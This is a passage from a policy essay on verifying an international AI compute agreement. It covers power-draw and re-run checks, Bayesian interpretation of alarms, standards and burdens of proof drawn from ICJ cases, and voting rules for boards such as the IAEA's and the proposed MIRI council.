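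At the 20,000-chip site, for example, the operator may have moved prompt reading onto separate servers or started a nightly evaluation of its models. Inspectors can check such an explanation by asking the operator to repeat the work while they watch the meter.

### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can also check whether declared work actually took place by rerunning random samples of it on hardware they trust and comparing the results with those claimed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain that this check must establish both that the declared work produces the claimed results and that the operator had no practical way to produce the same declaration without doing the work.

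Suppose a tenth of the inference the site declares never happened, and any fictitious sample would fail the check. Thirty random samples would then have a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of including at least one fictitious item. If only one item in a hundred were fictitious, the chance would fall to about 26%.

Comparing results is difficult when the declared work is training. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs starting from different random parameters produce different, equally valid models, so inspectors have no single correct result to look for. If the developer saves the model at intervals, inspectors can instead start from one saved version and re-run the short stretch of training to the next. Even then, the results may not match bit for bit, which *OVIG* (2026) says is difficult to achieve in training software optimised for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026)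 reports experiments in which small numerical differences between devices grew with the length of the stretch. Inspectors would therefore have to keep the stretches short and accept a margin of error.

A successful re-run shows that the declared work is genuine but cannot exclude other work. The site in the running example could have answered every user request it declared and also trained a model with its spare capacity. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies too much for the electricity bill to settle whether the site did other work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. Even if inspectors know the format of the declared work, in the worst case they cannot exclude hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity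 at that format. In a demonstration on real chips, the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

Re-running the declared work helps because it shows how much energy that work should have used. The limit falls to 0.34 if inspectors also know the chips' clock speed, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about idle power and the kind of work the operator might hide. But outsiders don't yet have a ready method for confirming the clock speed, and without it the limit stays near 1. Even if the 0.059 limit held at the 20,000-chip site, undetected work could reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Power measurements also could not settle a dispute about a run that exceeded its compute limit by 3%.

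### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know things that no instrument can record, such as who ordered a training run, what the model was for and whether the government had been told. Their testimony could decide a case in which a state blames a company for acting alone. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, of which five include whistleblower protection and four include interviews or other human intelligence. They expect smaller sites to leave less evidence of this kind because fewer people work there.

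A witness may be mistaken, afraid of their employer or eager to harm it, and none of these proposals gives a measured error rate for testimony. The most reliable use of testimony is to direct other checks. Specific claims give inspectors much more to check than a general statement that a company is cheating. If an engineer says that training took place in a particular building during a particular week, inspectors can compare this with chip records and meter readings.

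### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the alarm at the 20,000-chip site came from the five-minute power test, which detects 96% of undisguised runs and wrongly flags 1% of compliant records. The probability that the site is training depends on both these rates and the base rate, the share of sites that are cheating. If 100 sites out of 10,000 are cheating, the test flags 96 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 compliant sites. Only 96 of the 195 alarms, or 49%, are then correct.

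Bayes' rule does the same calculation with odds. The odds after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the test flags a cheating site than a compliant one. Here the ratio is 96% divided by 1%, or 96 to 1. If one site in a hundred is cheating, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99 and the odds after it are 96 to 99. The day-long test has a ratio of 870 to 1 even against the strongest disguise (87% divided by 0.1%), so its alarm raises the same starting odds to 870 to 99, a probability of about 90%. If only one site in a thousand is cheating, the probability after that alarm is about 47%.

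The 870-to-1 ratio is uncertain because it uses the nominal false-alarm rate. When Kimpson and colleagues checked that rate on 2,000 simulated compliant runs, three triggered an alarm, a rate of 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.44%). The table includes the measured rate and the upper end of the interval.

| Test that raised the alarm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of training if 1 site in 100 cheats | If 1 site in 1,000 cheats |
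|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes, no disguise | 96 | 49% | 9% |
| Five minutes, strongest disguise | 27 | 21% | 3% |
| One day, strongest disguise, nominal 0.1% false alarms | 870 | 90% | 47% |
| One day, strongest disguise, measured 0.15% | 580 | 85% | 37% |
| One day, strongest disguise, 0.44% | 198 | 67% | 17% |

Laboratory figures can mislead readers who overlook the base rate. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged a run as training, it was right 97% of the time, but 62% of their runs were training. If only one run in a hundred were training and the error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

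Nobody knows the base rate of cheating under an agreement that does not yet exist. An accuser will assume cheating is common and the accused state will insist it is rare, so they can draw different conclusions from the same alarm. A technical secretariat could reduce the disagreement by reporting the likelihood ratio and leaving the base rate to the governing board, which also has to decide how probable a breach must be before it makes a finding.

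Repeated testing also multiplies false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window produces about three false alarms per site per day. If the windows are independent, a compliant site has a 94% chance of at least one false alarm each day. An agreement covering 100 compliant sites would generate nearly 300 a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate on the spot. The day-long test avoids this by requiring evidence to build up, and in theory its false-alarm rate stays below 0.1% however long inspectors let it run. But if they restarted it every morning, a compliant site would have about a 31% chance of a false alarm within a year.

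Combining tests can raise the probability of training, but only to the extent that they give false alarms for different reasons. A nightly batch of evaluations could set off both a power meter and chip telemetry, so multiplying their likelihood ratios, 870 and 32, would overstate the evidence. At a base rate of one in a hundred, it would put the probability of training above 99%. A tip from an employee or a failed re-run would add more than a second sensor alarm, since a regular but innocent workload would not cause either.

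### From simulations to real sites

All the rates for whole-site power come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of their model on published measurements of data centres and chips, but they had to construct the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real power records. The inference half matters more for false accusations because it determines how often a compliant site raises an alarm. The guarantee behind the day-long test also assumes that an error in one window does not make an error in the next more likely, but real false alarms may cluster, because a piece of equipment that produces a misleading rhythm could do so for weeks.

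A small change in what compliant sites do would make a flag much weaker evidence of training. If one compliant site in a hundred runs a regular workload that always triggers the day-long test, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. At the same base rate of one in a hundred, the probability that a flagged site is training then falls from 90% to about 44%. The detection rates could also be wrong, because the simulations covered only training in which the chips work in step at roughly the expected speed, and a determined state might find a disguise that nobody has tried.

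The chip-level experiments used real hardware, but Gargiulo and Kulp measured only a single chip, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. None of the experiments reproduced a site with thousands of chips, many models and customers whose demand changes by the hour. If each of the 20,000 chips in the running example underwent one telemetry test with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, about 600 would trigger false alarms at a fully compliant site. Inspectors could look for chips that trigger alarms together, but false alarms could also occur together because the chips run much of the same software.

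Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting each facility's alarm threshold from its own power records, taken when no training is under way, and listing the misleading rhythms that its equipment produces. Both steps would make the false-alarm rate more realistic, but inspectors would need enough access to the site to confirm that the chips were not training during the recordings.

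## Standard and burden of proof

The governing board needs two rules to decide whether to make a finding when there is a 49% chance that the 20,000-chip site is training. The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before the board may find a breach. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays unresolved. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, dealt with the two under separate headings in *Croatia v Serbia* (2015). An agreement can also set them independently, so it could require a high standard for some breaches while placing the burden on the accused state to account for its chips.

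### From credible information to near-certainty

Courts and inquiries use several standards of proof, most of which have no official numerical probability. The lowest is credible information, meaning a specific report from a source that seems reliable. It justifies looking further even if the suspicion is probably wrong. An engineer's account of a training run in a named building could qualify. The next standard, reasonable grounds to believe, requires enough consistent information for a sensible person to conclude that something happened, although another sensible person might still doubt it. UN commissions of inquiry often use this standard, as does the OPCW team that identifies who used chemical weapons.

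"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. Lawyers also call it the preponderance of evidence, which *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) defines as one party's evidence having greater probative value than the other's. Clear and convincing evidence requires a probability well above that, and lawyers who put a number on it often choose about 75%. The commission that settled claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia adopted this standard because some accusations were so serious. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require for a conviction, means near-certainty.

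None of these standards corresponds to a detector's false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues set that rate at 1% for their five-minute test, but this doesn't mean that an alarm shows a 99% probability of training.

### Grave charges at the International Court of Justice

The ICJ has no fixed standard for all cases. Its judgments refer to "sufficient" evidence, proof "in a convincing manner" and "fully conclusive" evidence. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* suggests that these phrases are variants of the familiar standards. In a thesis on the Court's practice, Bills contrasts the "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" standards for grave allegations with a more flexible requirement that depends on context. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), Judge Rosalyn Higgins saw general agreement that graver charges need more confidence in the evidence, but the Court has never made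 clear how grave a charge must be before a higher standard applies.

The first case before the International Court of Justice, Corfu Channel (1949), shows how the Court treats evidence that the accused state controls. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. Britain could not prove who had laid them, but suggested that Yugoslavia had done so with Albania's collusion. The Court held that the evidence did not reach the degree of certainty needed for such a grave charge. But Britain succeeded on a narrower claim, that Albania must have known about the mines and failed to warn ships.

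The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the waters, and left the burden of proof with Britain. But Albania's control kept Britain from collecting direct evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had watched the channel closely, and experts concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court required such inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and found that these did meet that standard.

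A government accused of secret training would be in a similar position to Albania in Corfu Channel, because it controls the building, the records and the staff. A board that followed that judgment could rely on power readings and shipping records without a copy of the forbidden model, but the standard of proof would be the same.

In later cases, Bosnia and Croatia each accused Serbia of genocide. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) notes that the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for every element of the allegations. The Court allowed little flexibility, even though it is hard to obtain evidence that perpetrators intended to destroy a group. In these cases the Court had jurisdiction only over genocide. *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja* points out that international criminal tribunals can also try crimes against humanity, which are generally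 easier to prove, and that their prosecutors have sometimes avoided charging genocide for that reason.

An AI agreement should include a lesser charge that its board can consider when the evidence falls short of proving a forbidden training run. That evidence may still prove that the site did work it had not declared. A chip monitor that checks for any departure from recordings of declared work would be much better suited to proving undeclared work than to proving a forbidden run.

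### Weighing the two possible errors

A board can choose a standard by tradition, or it can work one out from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability of a breach, given all the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of a false finding and C2 the cost of a missed breach, each compared with making the right decision. A finding is wrong only if the state complied, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Declining to make a finding is wrong only if the state cheated, so its expected cost is p × C2. The finding is the cheaper choice when

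(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C1/(C1 + C2).

If a missed breach at the 20,000-chip site would do nine times as much harm as a false finding, the threshold for finding a breach is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and a probability of 49% is easily enough. If a false finding would do nine times as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, and 49% is far too low. Two honest board members who agree about what the instruments showed could therefore vote differently if they disagree about how harmful each error would be.

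The table shows which harms from mistaken findings would justify various thresholds. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence would need if one site in a hundred were cheating.

| Threshold | Costs that justify it | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A missed breach costs 9 times as much as a false finding | 11 |
| 50% | The two errors cost the same | 99 |
| 75% | A false finding costs 3 times as much as a missed breach | 297 |
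| 90% | A false finding costs 9 times as much | 891 |
| 99% | A false finding costs 99 times as much | 9,801 |

The five-minute power test has a ratio of 96, just short of the 50% threshold. The day-long test has a nominal ratio of 870 against the strongest disguise, just short of the 90% threshold. Neither is close to the 99% threshold, so a board that required something like proof beyond reasonable doubt could not rely on a power meter alone.

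*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the release of AI models. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, a regulator should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. A single regulator can set that ratio, but the parties to an AI agreement would disagree about it, because an accuser will emphasise the danger of a missed breach and the accused state the damage from a false finding.

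States could reduce this problem by agreeing on the threshold before there is anyone to accuse. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, recommend this for academic conferences and journals that police AI use by authors and reviewers. They think each should fix the rate of false accusations it will tolerate before it sees any cases, because nobody can choose the number honestly afterwards. States negotiating a treaty know more about their likely future role than a journal does, since each probably has a rival in mind. But a state that expects both to accuse and to be accused still has some reason to choose a threshold it could accept in either position.

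The formula also treats the decision as final, whereas a board can often wait for more evidence. If inspectors found evidence at the site that was independent of the first alarm and ten times as likely under a breach as under compliance, the probability of a breach would rise from 49% to about 91%. But the site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so the board may need to act before the inspectors have finished.

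### What the finding triggers

C1 and C2 both depend on how the board responds. C2 is the harm that the response would have prevented, which may be less than the whole harm from the breach. If sanctions take months to work, they cannot stop a training run that ends tomorrow, though they may still deter the next one. Switching off the chips can stop the run, and if the shutdown is a mistake, the operator loses some days of business.

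For a two-day shutdown, missing a breach might be four times as harmful as ordering the shutdown by mistake, which gives a threshold of 20%. For sanctions, imposing them by mistake might be three times as harmful as missing a breach, which gives a threshold of 75%. These ratios are only illustrative, but under them a board that believed the 49% figure should order the shutdown and not impose sanctions. If a finding of noncompliance automatically led to sanctions, the board would have to apply the 75% threshold to the finding too.

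Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia make the same distinction in their own field: they would accept a weakly calibrated detector if a flag only sent a paper to a human reader, but not if it could lead to rejection or a misconduct case. They would also allow "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. A governing board could use that category too. Without it, the accused state will present the absence of a finding as proof of its innocence.

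The cost rule also casts some doubt on the principle that graver charges always need stronger proof. A graver charge usually makes a false finding more harmful, but it may also make a missed breach more harmful, and the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. The genocide judgments came years after the killings, too late to prevent them. A board dealing with a training run in progress might still prevent the harm, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than the ICJ would accept.

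That reason applies more to the response than to the finding. A finding asserts that a state broke the agreement, so a board that made findings at a probability of 10% could be wrong in up to nine cases out of ten, and governments would soon stop believing the board. This damage to later cases is part of C1, although it is easy to overlook when estimating the harm from a single dispute. The threshold for a finding should therefore be above 50% even when a missed breach would be very harmful, provided the board can order inspections and temporary shutdowns without a finding.

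The formula is least helpful for the use of force. Scher and colleagues write that AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly lead to human extinction. If C2 were set that high, the formula would justify almost any response to almost any suspicion. But C2 should be lower for a single run slightly above 10^24 FLOP. They chose that limit partly because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, given current algorithms. C1 for an attack on a nuclear power's data centre includes the risk of war. When both values are enormous and uncertain, a small change in the assumptions can move the threshold from almost zero to almost 100%. Negotiators would do better to agree directly on a high standard of proof for using force.

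### Proving that nothing is missing

Normally whoever alleges a fact must prove it, so an accuser who cannot show that the site trained a model loses. Agreements that rely on declarations shift part of this burden to the declaring state, which must show that its declaration is correct and complete. Suppose the site's register lists 20,000 H100s but inspectors count 19,800. The missing 200 could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. Under the MIRI draft, the state must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips, obtain the Technical Body's approval and, if asked, produce custody records. The state therefore has to explain where the 200 chips went, and inspectors need not prove that the chips are running in secret.

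The draft shifts the burden in other places too. A developer that wants approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP must let the Technical Body review all its code and data, and the Technical Body can refuse approval if the access is insufficient. Sites that the Technical Body cannot verify must shut down. In both cases, the state loses computing time if a question remains unanswered. The draft also assumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. This is much harsher, because it attributes such a grave purpose to a developer without any proof. For genocide, by contrast, the ICJ required fully conclusive evidence of intent.

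The standard objection to shifting the burden is that nobody can prove a negative. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but would struggle to prove that it lacks one. It can credibly describe one research team's work without being able to show that no other team exists. Iraq faced this difficulty when it had to prove that it had disarmed. If an agreement required states to prove that no forbidden training was happening anywhere on their territory, even a compliant state would fail.

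Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which verification deals with the problem. Inspectors concentrate on declared sites and objects, which are limited in number and open to definite checks. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, using methods that do not rely on the state's word. Finally, because computing power is finite, the more of it a state accounts for, the less remains for hidden work. This accounting would miss chips from a secret factory, although the state would have to divert money and skilled staff to build and run one.

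Together, these methods may allow a state to show that no more than a few thousand chips are unaccounted for, although it cannot prove that it has no hidden chips. The remaining doubt still matters because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes, a violator will choose the part of the system where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest part. Even perfect records from declared sites would do little to show that there were no undeclared ones.

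Record-keeping is more useful for disputes about a known site. To show that the 20,000 chips did not train a model last Tuesday, the operator needs a complete log of what they did, because proving that they did the declared work does not rule out other work. Harack and colleagues propose that trusted hardware record all data passing between the important parts of a data centre and send inspectors a stream of cryptographic commitments, which hide the data but prevent the operator from changing them later. In a dispute, the operator could reveal the data to software in a neutral data centre, which would check them against the commitments and report only whether the site had complied. No existing system fully does this, but Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close.

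The ICJ has divided the burden of proof in a similar way. In the Diallo case (2010), Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied a Guinean businessman procedural rights. The Court held that a complainant cannot generally be expected to prove that an authority failed to do something, since an authority that followed the procedure can usually produce documents showing that it did. This moved the burden towards the side that would have had the records. An AI agreement could go further by making the failure to keep records a separate breach, which would be much easier to prove than a hidden training run.

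Even complete records can leave doubt if a breach would show up only rarely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives figures for tests of AI models. With even starting odds and an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay, a regulator needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate is one in a hundred, but 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand. Inspectors face the same problem, so an agreement should specify how many clean checks are enough, because otherwise an accuser can always ask for another.

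### When a state refuses access

A state that lacks a convincing answer may refuse to let inspectors in. The board could then draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavourable to the state. This inference is weaker the more often honest states would also refuse.

Suppose 90% of cheating states would refuse access to a site like the one in the running example, but only 10% of compliant states would. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of training from 49% to about 90%. If the site also does military work and 60% of compliant states would refuse, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 59%. Nobody has measured these rates, but a board should at least ask whether the state has another reason to keep inspectors out.

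Such reasons can be strong. Harack and colleagues cite research that attributes Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN inspectors to his fear that they would expose his security apparatus and help foreign powers attack his regime. A board that considered only the obstruction could easily have mistaken his effort to protect that apparatus for an effort to hide banned weapons.

The ICJ has been cautious about drawing inferences when a state withholds evidence as secret. In Corfu Channel, Britain withheld naval orders that the Court had asked to see, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. In Bosnia's genocide case, Serbia blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's records as military secrets. The Court did not order it to produce the full text and left the burden of proof with Bosnia. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing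 that it should have shifted the burden or drawn inferences more freely. His objection has force, because a state that can hide the best evidence without penalty has an incentive to do so.

An accused state may refuse inspection to hide a breach or to protect legitimate secrets. An AI agreement could partly resolve this ambiguity by offering a check that protects secrets. The MIRI draft already allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. If the state can have its logs tested in a neutral data centre without revealing them, it has less reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a breach. This works only if the state trusts the equipment, since a government that suspects a hidden flaw in it could still have an honest reason to refuse.

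If inspectors had a right to enter, the board can also avoid the inference by finding obstruction and leaving the charge of forbidden training undecided.

### What the AI drafts require

Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection, made at short notice at a suspected site, requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Protective Actions, which can include military attacks on AI hardware, require "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft defines neither phrase. "Evidence" may be meant to require more than "information", but how much more is unclear.

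Between these two stages, the Executive Council can respond once it "determines there was a violation", but the draft sets no standard for that determination. A council member could demand near-certainty in one case and accept a bare suspicion in the next without departing from the text. The draft also sets a lower explicit standard for Protective Actions, the harshest response, than many courts require for a civil debt. Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but these conditions govern the choice of action and do not make the accusation more likely to be true. A state taking such action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but need not publish its evidence.

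Other proposals also leave the level of proof open. Harack and colleagues argue that political leaders must decide how much certainty they need, weighing it against time, cost and security. They point out that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles came fairly close, but it took years to negotiate and covered only one kind of weapon. They also suggest that negotiators could adjust the level of certainty by combining more or fewer verification methods. Using more methods would improve the evidence, but a board would still have to decide when it was good enough.

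*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings and attribution among the wider challenges for verification and describes them as possibly manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. It does not cover enforcement or collective decision-making, so it does not need to specify how much confidence a finding requires. The MIRI draft is more open to criticism on this point because it is written as a treaty and its provisions extend to the use of force.

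A graded standard of proof suits these decisions better than a single one, because their consequences differ. Credible information could remain enough for an inspection, and reasonable grounds to believe could justify a temporary shutdown. A finding of forbidden training could require clear and convincing evidence, and any use of force could require something close to certainty. Applying one standard to every decision, such as clear and convincing evidence, would be simpler and would protect states from weak accusations, but it would also block inspections until the board had the kind of evidence that inspections are meant to supply.

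Under a graded scale, states would argue about which standard applied, and a temporary shutdown that the board kept renewing could punish a state as severely as sanctions while requiring much less proof. The agreement could limit such renewals by giving each shutdown an expiry date and requiring stronger evidence for every extension. At the 20,000-chip site, a 49% probability might then justify switching the chips off for two days, but the board would need more evidence than the original alarm to keep them off for a month.

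## Who decides, and by what vote

Someone has to apply the standard of proof. In the case of the 20,000-chip site, they have to decide what the chips were used for, whether that use broke the agreement and how to respond.

An agreement can give all three decisions to one body or divide them among several. The table compares three arms control arrangements with two draft agreements on AI. One draft is MIRI's. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This second draft shares much of its wording with MIRI's, and its drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

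| Arrangement | What happened | Whether it is a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russia) | Each party, from inspections, satellites and exchanged data | Each party for itself; a joint commission if both agree | Each party |
| IAEA | Inspectors | Board of Governors | The Board; the UN Security Council for sanctions |
| OPCW | Inspectors and fact-finding missions | Executive Council and the conference of all members | The conference; the Security Council in grave cases |
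| MIRI draft | Technical Body, alongside US and Chinese intelligence | United States and China, by consensus | The same two; any party may also act alone |
| Book treaty | Technical Secretariat | 15-member council, by majority | The same council; any party may also act alone |

At the IAEA, more than a year can pass between finding a state in noncompliance and reporting it to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, but reporting the breach took another resolution, which the Board passed only in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* calls the step largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any Security Council sanctions.

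### Parties, boards, experts and courts

The United States and the Soviet Union never let anyone else judge compliance with their nuclear arms treaties. Under the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the START treaties on long-range weapons, each side inspected the other and drew its own conclusions. They discussed disputes in joint commissions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the START I commission, where diplomats, military officers and technical experts met confidentially several times a year. It decided by consensus, as did its successor under New START, so neither commission could find against a party without that party's agreement. The arrangement worked for ordinary disputes, and the two sides resolved those that arose under START I.

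New START's commission worked less well once Russia stopped attending. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, the first formal American accusation since it took effect in 2011. Russia had refused to reschedule inspections after a pause during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries promised to keep to the limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could confirm as easily that the other was doing so.

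A government that decides for itself doesn't need a vote, can use intelligence it would not share with other states, and can move as fast as its analysts. But its finding does not bind anyone else, and the accused state can publish the opposite conclusion the same day. For example, the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not inspect.

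A political board brings in more governments. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA Board, 13 go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 elected members, with a fixed number from each region and some seats reserved for the states with the most advanced chemical industries in their region. A board's main advantage is that its members are the governments whose help the response may need. A government that has voted for a finding will find it awkward to say the facts are unclear when others later ask it to join in sanctions. The main objection is that delegates vote on instructions from governments with other interests at stake. Many also abstain, and others can't tell whether they doubted the evidence or wanted to avoid offending someone.

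An AI agreement could instead let a panel of, say, nine engineers and statisticians, serving in a personal capacity, decide whether a state has broken it. Many of the likely disputes are technical, and most diplomats would need help to judge whether computation repeated after a crash counts towards a limit, or whether a nightly batch of evaluations explains a power reading. A panel could also publish the probability it assigns to a violation, along with its members' dissents, whereas a board usually publishes only a resolution.

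Technical expertise does not settle how much risk of a false finding to accept, because governments would bear the consequences. Suitable experts are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. An expert panel would have to recruit from the companies it might judge or rely on people who had never trained a frontier model.

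A court or arbitrator would hear both sides and give reasons, which parties to later disputes could cite. The IAEA Board would have benefited from a similar practice in 2004 and 2005, when it treated Libya, South Korea and Egypt differently without a resolution explaining why. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. The MIRI draft's article on disputes borrows from that convention but does not mention a court.

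Courts are slow. In the Corfu Channel case, the mines exploded in 1946 and the court gave its judgment in 1949. A court also needs both states to accept its jurisdiction, and a government whose best evidence comes from a spy may prefer losing the case to revealing the source. Judges would be most useful for recurring questions about what the agreement means, such as whether ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model are one breach or none. One ruling would settle that question for later cases, and it would not be needed within hours.

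It is probably best for experts to report the facts and for a board to decide whether they amount to a breach, with a court available to settle disputes over the agreement's wording. The drawback is delay, because the accused state can try to reopen the facts at each stage.

### Counting the votes

The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives each Board member one vote. Budget decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, while most other decisions, including findings of noncompliance, need only a majority of those members. The Board can decide, also by a majority, to require two-thirds for other kinds of question. Under the usual meaning of "present and voting", abstentions do not count. A quorum is two-thirds of all Board members, or 24 of 35.

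The OPCW's Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, so 28 of the 41 must vote in favour, however many abstain or stay away. Procedural questions need a simple majority, and a separate rule covers attempts to stop a challenge inspection.

A decision by consensus passes if no member objects, even if some abstain. The START commissions worked this way, as does the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Wasil and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on consensus can lead to gridlock. Russia has obstructed updates to Wassenaar's control lists since it invaded Ukraine, and the other members could not expel it even if most wanted to, because the group has no expulsion procedure and some members would object.

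Three recent votes on Iran show how much the voting rule matters. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*). In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call on Iran for information about its bombed nuclear sites and its enriched uranium (the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The totals omit two members in the first vote and one in each of the others.

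| Rule | June 2025 (19–3–11) | June 2026 (21–3–10) | September 2026 (23–3–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present and voting (actual rule) | Passes; needs 12 | Passes; needs 13 | Passes; needs 14 |
| Two-thirds of those present and voting | Passes; needs 15 | Passes; needs 16 | Passes; needs 18 |
| Majority of all 35 members | Passes; needs 18 | Passes; needs 18 | Passes; needs 18 |
| Two-thirds of all 35 members | Fails by 5 | Fails by 3 | Fails by 1 |
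| Consensus | Fails; 3 objections | Fails; 3 objections | Fails; 3 objections |

Only three governments opposed each resolution, so the abstentions decide the result under the OPCW's rule, where an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's rule ignores abstentions, which leaves the outcome to the members who vote for or against. In principle, a finding could pass under that rule by two votes to one if every other member present abstained.

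This comparison applies different rules to the same votes, but governments might have voted differently under a different rule. The sponsors of the September 2026 resolution did not need a 24th vote, and might have won one if they had. Some governments may also have supported the resolution because it was going to pass anyway. The comparison is more reliable for consensus, because Iran's supporters would have had even more reason to object if a single objection could have blocked the resolution. Iran's mission complained afterwards that the Board had adopted the September resolution "nonconsensually", although the Statute does not require consensus.

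A stricter voting rule prevents some false findings of breach but misses more real breaches. Suppose a board has 35 members who never abstain, and each judges the evidence independently and is right 60% of the time. A simple majority wrongly finds a breach in about 11% of compliant cases and misses about 11% of breaches. Requiring 24 votes cuts false findings to about 0.06% of compliant cases, but the board misses about 80% of breaches. Real members read the same secretariat report and often vote in blocs, so a large board is much less reliable than this calculation suggests. Still, an agreement that requires both a high standard of proof and the votes of two-thirds of all members would protect the accused state twice, perhaps without the negotiators intending it.

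A majority of all members, 18 of 35, seems a sensible rule for findings. All three Iran resolutions would have passed under this rule, but a few members could not adopt a finding while most of the board abstained.

### Two councils for AI

The MIRI draft requires consensus for the Executive Council's "proactive" decisions and has no separate rule for findings. A determination that the United States or China had broken the agreement would therefore presumably need that country's own consent. A lawyer could argue that a response to a complaint is not "proactive", a word the draft leaves undefined, but even a majority vote would require both of the council's two members to agree.

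Barring the accused country from voting would not help either, because the accuser would then decide alone. The finding would amount to a national compliance report issued in the Council's name. The Council could make a finding against a third country that both powers distrusted, but it could not settle an accusation by one member against the other. A third member could break the tie if the Council voted by majority, but under the consensus rule each new member would add another veto.

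Scher and colleagues defend the two-power design mainly as realistic. They argue that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, and that both would have an outsized say over the restrictions whatever the text said. Having few decision-makers also lets the agreement adapt quickly. Because the two governments do not trust each other, Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on verification based on its own analysis. The draft therefore has each run its own verification effort, and requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to both, unfiltered. The draft centralises only what is necessary to give each country the assurance it needs, so that each gives up as little autonomy as possible. Requiring consensus also makes it harder to relax the limits under short-term pressure. Other powerful states could join the Council later, but the draft deliberately does not specify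 which ones.

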